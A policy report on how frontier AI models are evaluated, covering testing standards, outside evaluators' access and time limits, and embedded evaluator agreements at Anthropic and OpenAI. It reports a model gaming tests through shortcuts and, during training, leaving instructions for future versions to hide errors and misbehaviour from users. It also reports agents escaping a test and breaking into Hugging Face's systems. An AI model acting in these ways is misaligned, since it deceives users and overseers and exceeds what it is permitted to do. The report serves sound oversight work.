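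The Network started with automated tests because it expects them to be among the first that new evaluators run. It also believes that many of its practices apply to agentic tests, and refers readers to METR's example protocol for those and to the research organisation RAND for uplift studies. According to UK AISI, the members will now work on further best practices, particularly for agentic capabilities. For now, though, a developer could follow the guide and still have no internationally agreed method for producing most of the evidence it needs for a release.

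The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so even on the tests it covers, evaluators who all arrive at 52% can still disagree about whether the model has reached a threshold. In a paper for evaluators with limited resources, INESIA, France's national evaluation institute, recommends first establishing which decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. To help prevent such disagreements, anyone approving a protocol could ask for these three answers in writing before the run.

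### Approval of the test itself

The UK institute's standard for tests of autonomous AI does include a formal approval. Black, Arbeid and colleagues, in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, set out what outside developers of tests must do before the institute will add their work to its own collection. The test has to run on Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software, and score every attempt automatically. Its creators must also:

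- show that a human or a frontier model can complete at least one example, and one from each category if the test has several;
- run the test on a frontier model and read the logs for technical failures that could lower its score;
- write checks for any scoring code or tools that they built;
- include a unique string of characters, by which the institute can later detect whether the test has leaked into a model's training data.

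The standard also recommends, but does not require, that creators consult an expert about how a professional would do the task, since experts may have tools that make it much easier. It recommends limiting the use of language models in scoring to comparing an answer with a known correct one, because ratings by models are known to have problems with accuracy and bias.

A reviewer from the institute then examines the code, and the institute accepts the test only after the reviewer approves it. This resembles sign-off because the approval is recorded, comes from someone other than the test's creator, and is given before the institute uses the test. But the reviewer approves only the test, not a complete protocol for using it on a particular model, which would include the developer's token budget, threshold and plan for interpreting the score. In the invented network test, such a reviewer might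 have caught the forgotten password but would have had no authority over the pass mark of three.

### Standards for reporting

STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) applies at the end of the process, when developers report on their tests. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it as a checklist for these reports and consulted experts from government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies. It currently covers chemical and biological risks, according to the *November 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, whose staff contributed to the standard.

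*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) justifies the checklist on the grounds that developers sometimes test models under severe time pressure before release, and that fuller reports would let more experts find problems and suggest better methods. The checklist is voluntary, and because readers review finished work, their criticism comes too late to improve the test that informed the release.

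*What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute and published by the government's innovation and science department (ISED), argues that evaluators should disclose enough for others to interpret a result and, where feasible, repeat the test. It makes an exception for details that could help an attacker or contaminate future tests, such as biological and cyber datasets or successful jailbreaks. The exception is reasonable, but it leaves the public least able to check the tests for some of the most dangerous capabilities. Someone with confidential access has to check those tests, and the public has to trust that person.

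### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

AEF-1 deals with that problem of trust. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of organisations that test AI, wrote the standard, titled in full *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Speakers at the Forum's launch event came from Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI. METR, whose staff contributed to the text, says the standard covers independence, access and transparency.

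Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes and criticises the conditions on independence. They include the following:

- The company that provides the AI system must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or one of its direct competitors.
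- The evaluator must disclose any share in its ownership that a competitor of the provider holds.

Evaluators answer these questions in a checklist. AEF-1 binds only those who adopt it, and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. The conditions on control and conflicts concern who does the evaluation, so an evaluator could meet all of them while using a protocol that nobody else had approved.

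Bak-Coleman argues that the conditions miss obvious conflicts of interest. The employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at the same time, so it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the employment question was "No".

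Bak-Coleman learned of those discussions from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond the specific question. This suggests that the broader duty to disclose conflicts can work when an evaluator takes it seriously. His other examples are less reassuring. One person who worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had recently left OpenAI, whose models the report evaluated, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention it. These cases are evidence of gaps in disclosure, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

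The condition on control also has a gap, because it rules out control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly rule out control by one of its competitors. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an evaluator in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still do the evaluation. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

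The Forum could close these gaps by adding a look-back period and a question about job offers. It could also adopt a rule used by the two American heart associations that Bak-Coleman cites. Their experts may discuss a treatment guideline but may not vote on recommendations that affect a company they have ties to. Under a similar rule for AI, a reviewer with a conflict of interest could comment on a protocol but not sign off on it.

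Evaluators' worry that they will lose future access if they write a critical report would be harder to remove. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this. Disclosure would not help much, since almost every evaluator that depends on developers for access would have to disclose the same thing.

### General standards from NIST and ISO/IEC

NIST is also drafting a more general standard on AI testing for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish technical standards. In its outline, NIST proposes a high-level framework to help organisations design their own tests. It does not expect to prescribe particular methods, because these are changing too quickly. After handing over the draft, NIST expects to have no more influence on the final standard than a typical contributor.

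A draft ISO/IEC specification covers how to verify and validate AI systems from initial design through monitoring in use. Its methods include simulation and mathematical proof that a system has some property. Proof is useful when engineers can state the property exactly, but nobody has an exact statement of "will not help build a weapon". Another ISO/IEC specification gives guidance on judging the quality of AI systems. According to its entry in the AI Standards Hub, it sets no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary from system to system.

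NIST is trying a different way to make scores comparable with a programme called AITE, described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. Using a common set of hidden questions removes some of the differences between evaluators. Under a written standard, evaluators can only be asked to report those differences.

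| Document | Written by | What it governs | Whom it binds | Independent approval of a protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 (initial draft) | NIST | Design and conduct of automated tests | Nobody | Not required |
| Best practice for automated evaluation | International Network | Design and conduct of automated tests | Nobody | Recommends approving experiments, but names no approver |
| Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard | Black and colleagues at the UK institute | Design and quality of a test | Those who submit tests to the institute | The institute approves the test, but not a protocol for a particular model |
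| STREAM | McCaslin and colleagues | Reporting | Nobody | Not required |
| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluators' independence, access and transparency | Evaluators who adopt it | Not part of the conditions on control and conflicts |
| Proposed testing standard for ISO/IEC | NIST | General approach to testing | Nobody | Not required |

### Whether to standardise now

The mistaken comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores came from different harnesses, is a good argument for common methods. Readers could correct it only because ARC Prize had also run both models in its Standard harness. Without a shared method, readers may be unable to correct such mistakes.

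The opposing worry is that a standard may preserve a method after it has stopped working. The UK institute's evaluation standard shows how this can happen. Black and colleagues wrote it under the institute's old name, which was dropped in February 2025. Much of the quality checking it requires guards against scores that are too low. Creators have to search the logs for faults that made a model underperform, but not for shortcuts that made it seem better than it was. The standard also bars manual steps in scoring. A test that met the standard could therefore have counted every one of GPT-5.6 Sol's shortcuts as a success, unless someone did more than it required.

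NIST leaves specific methods out of its proposed international standard, so the standard will not date quickly. But two evaluators could both follow it and still disagree about budgets, harnesses and cheating, the choices that affect scores most. A better compromise would be to standardise practices that change slowly, such as defining the quantity being measured, reporting the budget and recording every change to the plan. Token limits and the list of known shortcuts could go in an annex with a short expiry date.

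Companies' influence on standards is a separate concern. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked NIST to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI and pointed to the Forum's own technical reports as a record of relevant practices. The request has technical merit, because testing a frontier model differs from testing a narrow system and developers know the most about how to test frontier models. But following it would also make the tested companies' current practices the starting point for judging them.

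Abdu and Jacobs, in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, raise the related objection that policymakers invoke evaluations as if they were standards, which people associate with deliberation, expertise and consensus. A company's test can then gain public authority without having gone through such a process.

Company influence matters more for some standards than for others. Developers have little to gain from distorting a rule about recording software versions, and their engineers may well write the best one. They have much more to gain from a lenient definition of independence or of a passing score, so outsiders should make the final decision on those.

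No standard requires outside approval of protocols, and neither concern explains why. A rule requiring approval could name who must approve a plan, and when, without prescribing a single method, so it would still work after today's harnesses and budgets are out of date.

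## How do outside evaluators test a model before release?

No standard requires outside approval, so developers and evaluators negotiate each pre-release test separately. The evaluator usually writes its own protocol, which has to fit the time and access the developer offers.

### One engagement from contract to system card

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol for biological risk before OpenAI released it to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio has published both its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and the terms on which it does all such work. Together, these documents show who controls the protocol at each step of an engagement.

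The evaluator and the AI company first agree on a contract. SecureBio asks some companies to cover testing costs and takes no money from others, but it never accepts funding that depends on the results. It also bars companies from training their models on its questions. Neither side has settled a protocol yet, but the company can already limit SecureBio's protocol through the dates and model versions it offers.

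SecureBio then chooses the scope and methods. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it ran four tests of biological knowledge and three sets of longer tasks in which the model used software tools. SecureBio's biologists also questioned the model freely.

The developer decides what access evaluators get. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. OpenAI gave SecureBio several checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of development) and told it which one represented the launch candidate. OpenAI also switched off its biological content filters and provided a "railfree" variant without learned refusal behavior.

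One of SecureBio's tasks was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools of companies that sell DNA. The launch candidate refused outright, so SecureBio could not have measured this ability without the railfree variant. That variant set a new record and usually found a known, though inconvenient, way past one commercial screening program.

The choice of checkpoint may also affect scores. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. That puts GPT-5.5 at about 59%, but the pre-release GPT-5.5 checkpoint that SecureBio tested in April scored 53.2%. Changes to the model before release, or to the test setup, could account for the gap.

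During the test, OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's best performance, and SecureBio decided which to use. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private. For its other private tests, it withholds the answers from developers and reports only overall scores, so that nobody can tune a model to particular questions. This also makes it harder for a developer to spot errors in the answer key.

SecureBio analyses the results and writes the draft. The developer then reads it and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to remove. Under SecureBio's terms, developers have no authority to remove unfavourable results, and SecureBio states whether any redaction affects its conclusions. However, OpenAI's published contract excerpts include a written approval clause that could let the company delay an unfavourable report without redacting anything.

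SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when it considers disclosure appropriate, so that readers don't see its findings only out of context. This makes sense because the developer alone controls the system card. According to Brundage and colleagues, system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and developers sometimes don't name them.

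SecureBio tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol only after the limited release. The model answered 99% of safe biological prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio's earlier test could not have measured how well the complete safeguards worked, because OpenAI had switched off the filters so that SecureBio could measure the model's capability.

### Government and private evaluators

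Most private evaluators specialise: SecureBio in biology, METR in long autonomous tasks, Apollo Research in deception and Irregular in hacking.

The main government testers are AISI in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US. CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Governments can contribute knowledge that companies lack. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside testing especially helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may not have the data or expertise.

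Government testers have also received unusually detailed information about safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, the software that screens requests and answers. The companies also shared how the safeguards fit together, their known weaknesses and the scores the classifiers produced. Testers can use this information to target weak points instead of guessing where they are.

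Government evaluators have not always had more time than private ones. AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can build and keep enough expertise to do most of this work, and would prefer that private auditors do it under government oversight.

### Who examines the developer's own protocol

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments by their purpose:

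- Confirmation: the outsider checks how the developer carried out its own tests and whether the conclusions follow from the results.
- Robustness: the outsider examines the developer's safety claims with different methods, or tries to break through the safeguards.
- Supplementation: the outsider provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance by designing a biology test for the developer's internal use.

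Outside evaluators examine the developer's protocol only in confirmation. A robustness test can cast doubt on the developer's conclusion, but the evaluator may never see the protocol behind it. In supplementation, the developer hires an outsider to help with the test, not to judge it, though the outsider may write part of the protocol.

OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an outside evaluator ran its own tests on both models and found a similar improvement, OpenAI's claim would become more believable, but the figure itself would remain unchecked. To confirm the figure, someone would have to find out how OpenAI chose the tasks and what triggered a flag, and then rerun at least a sample.

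To rerun a developer's tests, an evaluator needs a nearly identical model and a complete record of the original procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. The Forum acknowledges that these are often difficult to get. Evaluators therefore tend to rerun only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The hypothetical network test would qualify because the model solved two networks and the pass mark was three.

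Without running any tests, a reviewer can also check the developer's reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe. The Forum lists errors to look for, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But like any document review, this can miss what happens in practice.

The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, and that models near or above one might need robustness tests as well. This is a reasonable way to allocate scarce experts, but it relies on an estimate of how far the model is from the threshold. That estimate comes from the developer's own tests, so a faulty protocol could make a model appear to need less scrutiny than it does.

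Robustness tests avoid one weakness of confirmation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to ensure results mean much beyond a test's specific settings. An evaluator that reran the developer's test perfectly would still have this problem, but one that used different methods would not be tied to the same settings.

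### What evaluators can learn from each level of access

Evaluators' access to a model limits what they can conclude. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and permission to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). White-box access lets the evaluator see the internal workings in full and change them.

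Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who samples 500 answers has about a 61% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely the model is to give that answer without waiting for it to appear. Fine-tuning also helps, by bringing out abilities that the model's safety training hides.

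Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels (AL):

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including earlier checkpoints, a version that does not refuse, and the written reasoning | The company's assertions about its results | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangers or weaknesses |
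| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days | More reliably, how capable the model is and how well its safeguards resist targeted attacks |
| AL3 | Adds full access to the internal workings and the classifiers | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Most accurately, how dangerous the model could be, and whether the company's reported results hold up |

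A reviewer of the developer's protocol needs information more than access to the model. At AL1, the evaluator has to take the developer's tests on trust. As an example, Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. At AL2, the evaluator can judge the methods, and at AL3 it can compare the reported results with the transcripts. Even at AL3, the developer does not have to show anyone its plan before running the test.

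Charnock and colleagues propose AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. They believe companies could provide AL2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, which its developer does not release for download.

They are less consistent about time. They say evaluators at AL1 have too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, but they also give those evaluators at least 20 business days, which they elsewhere consider enough for both.

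### The four AI Assurance Levels

An evaluator could have excellent access to a model and still know little about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL), which rates how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions about both the company and its models.

- AAL-1, limited assurance: auditors spend between a few weeks and a few months on one system and mostly accept the company's statements. They can find dangers that standard tests bring out, but not those that require sophisticated elicitation.
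- AAL-2, moderate assurance: auditors spend months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating a sample of the company's own evaluations. They can detect careless work and cherry-picked results, but they assume that the company is not deliberately deceiving them.
- AAL-3, high assurance: auditors work with the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything. They should uncover most concealment, including large training runs that the company has not disclosed.
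- AAL-4, very high assurance: several independent teams monitor the company continuously and make unannounced inspections. Their methods have to catch deliberate deception even by a company with great resources, as inspectors try to do under arms control treaties.

By one very uncertain estimate, an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

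Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices" and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Most current work falls below AAL-1 because most evaluators have only the same access as the public.

At AAL-2, one level above the best current practice, auditors would first repeat the company's own tests. They would also check that the model they examined is the one the company deploys. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio relied on OpenAI to identify the checkpoint that represented the launch candidate.

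### SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra

Evaluators can get far less time than any of these levels would require. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its public release. According to the disclosure NPR describes, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received only four business days, or six calendar days. SecureBio noted that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

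SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 gives some idea of what an evaluator can do in such a short period. SecureBio had access to the model from 2 to 9 April 2026, two calendar days more than it had for Astra. It ran its knowledge tests and tool-based tasks, and three specialists spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model. It did not systematically test whether users could get around the safeguards, so it could not say whether a highly motivated user would succeed.

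If SecureBio had discovered a dangerous ability on the second day, the finding would have been valid despite the short deadline. But finding nothing in four days is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Time limits therefore most weaken reassuring results, which a developer needs if it wants to release a model.

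Under its terms, SecureBio must disclose how long it had access and, if that was not long enough, how the lack of time probably affected its judgement of the risk, so readers can at least take this into account.

Other evaluators face similar deadlines. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. He expects the shortage of time to get worse. If he meant calendar days, evaluators have at most ten business days to prepare, test and write up their findings. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

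### Why developers set limits, and how evaluators answer

Developers' most serious reason for limiting evaluators' access is security. A version of a model that never refuses would be as useful to a criminal as to an evaluator, and the danger grows with the model's abilities. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Sharing details of the safeguards is also risky, because those details would help an attacker find weaknesses.

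Charnock and colleagues reply that a company can let evaluators work with a model through its own servers, so the model never leaves them. It can also issue temporary accounts, record everything evaluators do, and keep the most sensitive documents in an on-site reading room. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to prove they can protect such material before they receive any of it, and wants companies to share only the minimum necessary. The first condition is fair, but the second is open to abuse if the developer decides what is necessary, because the developer might prefer not to share a record that would expose a badly designed test.

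Confidentiality is a related concern. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator that works for several rivals could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers as a precedent, where separate teams examine a rival's secrets but stay out of business decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict. They also describe a technical method that keeps the evaluator's tests secret from the company and the company's model secret from the evaluator. AISI and Anthropic have tried it, but only on small systems not in commercial use. The evaluators' reply is therefore more convincing for the limited grey-box access of AL2 than for full white-box access.

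Longer tests also take up developers' staff time and can delay a release. The model may change in the meantime, so the evaluator may test a version quite different from the one the company sells. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation, and that both sides use standard terms to shorten negotiations. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, since log-probabilities yield precise estimates from fewer runs. Extra documents help less because evaluators have no time to read them during a short test.

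Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that testing is rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate their terms. An evaluator that refuses a four-day test may not get to test the model.

The release schedule explains a four-day limit better than security and confidentiality do. Those are good reasons to control what an evaluator sees, but most of the exposure comes from granting access at all, and another two weeks under the same controls would add comparatively little. To ease the time pressure, developers could let evaluators start on an early checkpoint, use the first weeks to prepare tests and fix faults, and then repeat the most important tests on the final version. OpenAI already gave SecureBio several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers and evaluators would still have to reserve enough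 days at the end for the repeat tests and agree on what to do if the final version scored differently.

Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the developer, as auditors do in other fields. That would give developers a reason to cooperate, but an evaluator that depends on their goodwill for its next test would find it hard to penalize a refusal.

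## What can evaluators working inside the companies see and say?

Given more days with GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio would have learned more about the model but little about how OpenAI itself had tested it. An evaluator who receives a finished model sees neither its training data nor the developer's internal test records, and both can change what a good score means. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* relays an example from John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research: if a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only someone with access to this kind of internal information can tell whether the developer trained it to do well on that test.

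Testing just before release also misses problems that arise earlier. METR argued in January 2025 that such testing is not an adequate way to manage models' risks, because models can be dangerous before public deployment. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports a later case in which OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, had begun leaving instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

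Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems, records or staff. METR tried this on a small scale before the term became common. In spring 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research did similar work at OpenAI. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site, and their company-issued devices never left the building.

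### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September 2026, the heads of both companies promised much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that all frontier AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models behave as intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge. OpenAI was then under pressure because in July its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

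"Employee-like" could mean many things, because a company's employees do not all see the same information. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a more exact definition in an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. They set five minimum conditions:

- Independence. No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator, has other significant business with it, or pays it according to its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
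- Variety. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Transparency. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company can redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and within a time limit.
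- Protection from retaliation. A company cannot punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for instance with lawsuits, and their funding continues.
- Access. Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and can talk to relevant staff one to one. The only exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Some signatories, including the chief executive of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio, work for organisations that would benefit from these conditions, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. Even these signatories did not ask for a say over the developer's protocols. An evaluator could be granted all five conditions and still have no right to approve a test before the company runs it.

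### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day the letter appeared. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, assess alignment and do red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. Embedded evaluators would be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about releasing them and speak directly to employees. But Anthropic had not yet worked out many of the details, and it noted that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

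The agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is more specific. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The Forum's letter allows for excluding customer data, but not the other two. Evaluators who cannot see a model's architecture may struggle to explain why the model has suddenly improved, though they can still study what it does.

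Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrowly defined investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| 3 | Employee-like | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the top tier and SecureBio is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. That is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own terms, which give developers no authority to remove unfavourable results. Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, so SecureBio has something to lose if the review displeases the company.

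Even in the top tier, six people can read only a fraction of what a large AI company produces. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures developed over decades. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's opinion comes from experience with security audits, and he has not studied METR's work, but the problem he describes is real. A small team has to choose what to read, so a reassuring report from it is little evidence about the records it never opened.

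### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI made agreements with four organisations, each on a separate subject, instead of giving one organisation broad access. It announced the agreements on 16 November.

Apollo Research has the most precisely defined task. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and look for subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. The announcement quoted by thezvi lists four claims for them to assess:

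1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

Each claim is specific enough for evidence to refute it. One clear incident in the company's logs would disprove the third claim. But clean logs would support it only to the extent that OpenAI's monitoring can recognise subversion, so the third claim depends on the fourth. An outsider with only the finished model could test the second claim but would have little evidence about the other three.

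Apollo will see relevant code, datasets and records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts. It can also query intermediate versions of models. But this access covers only the models and periods that Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has promised not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

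Apollo's access to staff is much narrower than an employee's. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest people. If any other employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Requiring confirmation has some merit, since one engineer may be mistaken about a system that others built. But an employee who is not on the approved list and knows that a test is badly designed cannot discuss it with Apollo in confidence.

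METR has more freedom over its methods. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample versions of the model from the run, transcripts and monitoring records. Within the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. A fixed list of questions would be a poor way to look for failures that nobody has anticipated. OpenAI and METR plan a separate assessment of whether the company's monitors can recognise dangerous behaviour. They were still discussing its scope in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

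Goodfire's role is closer to technical support. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weak evidence for outsiders who want an independent opinion.

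### Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests

The agreement with Transluce comes closest to outside review of a developer's protocols, because Transluce will study OpenAI's own tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work on site for six weeks, starting in early December 2026. They will examine OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves after the later stages of training. They want to find out how well these tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, a question of construct validity that readers of a system card can rarely answer.

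Transluce's staff will have:

- selected internal evaluations that OpenAI has not published;
- a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs;
- documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough;
- a handful of models, at least one of which only OpenAI's staff can use, with their unedited written reasoning;
- permission to run some of Transluce's own tools and tests on those models.

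Together, these would let Transluce find faults that neither a written protocol nor a finished model would reveal. Suppose OpenAI tests for deception by asking a model to report on its own work, and the model is honest every time. Transluce could give the model a different task with a stronger incentive to lie. If the model then lied, the first test would be too narrow to support a general claim of honesty. The transcripts might also show that the model had recognised that it was being tested in the original task.

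Transluce can judge only the evaluations it gets to see, and those may be only the best-designed ones. It can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

OpenAI also has to approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but the company under review is an odd choice to judge whether its reviewers have conflicts. Transluce's published terms don't set a cooling-off period, which is a minimum wait before a person can move between an evaluator and a company it evaluates. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

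If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the dispute with its contact at the company, then with the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so OpenAI's staff cannot hide criticism of the tests from its members.

The public will learn less than the committee. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", a much broader category than the Forum's letter would allow. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI's tests missed deception in the newest internal model but worked well on released ones, the committee would learn of the failure but the public would not. This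 is a serious restriction because one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators was to cover models before their release.

Transluce's published terms give it no power to approve a protocol, require changes to one or stop OpenAI from relying on the results. Most of its material will come from tests that OpenAI has already designed and run. The pilot is therefore a review rather than a sign-off, although OpenAI could use the findings to improve its next round of tests.

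The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. According to Infobae, Transluce also plans to study how OpenAI uses these test results when deciding whether a model is ready for release. That study would provide evidence on whether better tests lead to different decisions, which the six-week pilot does not answer.

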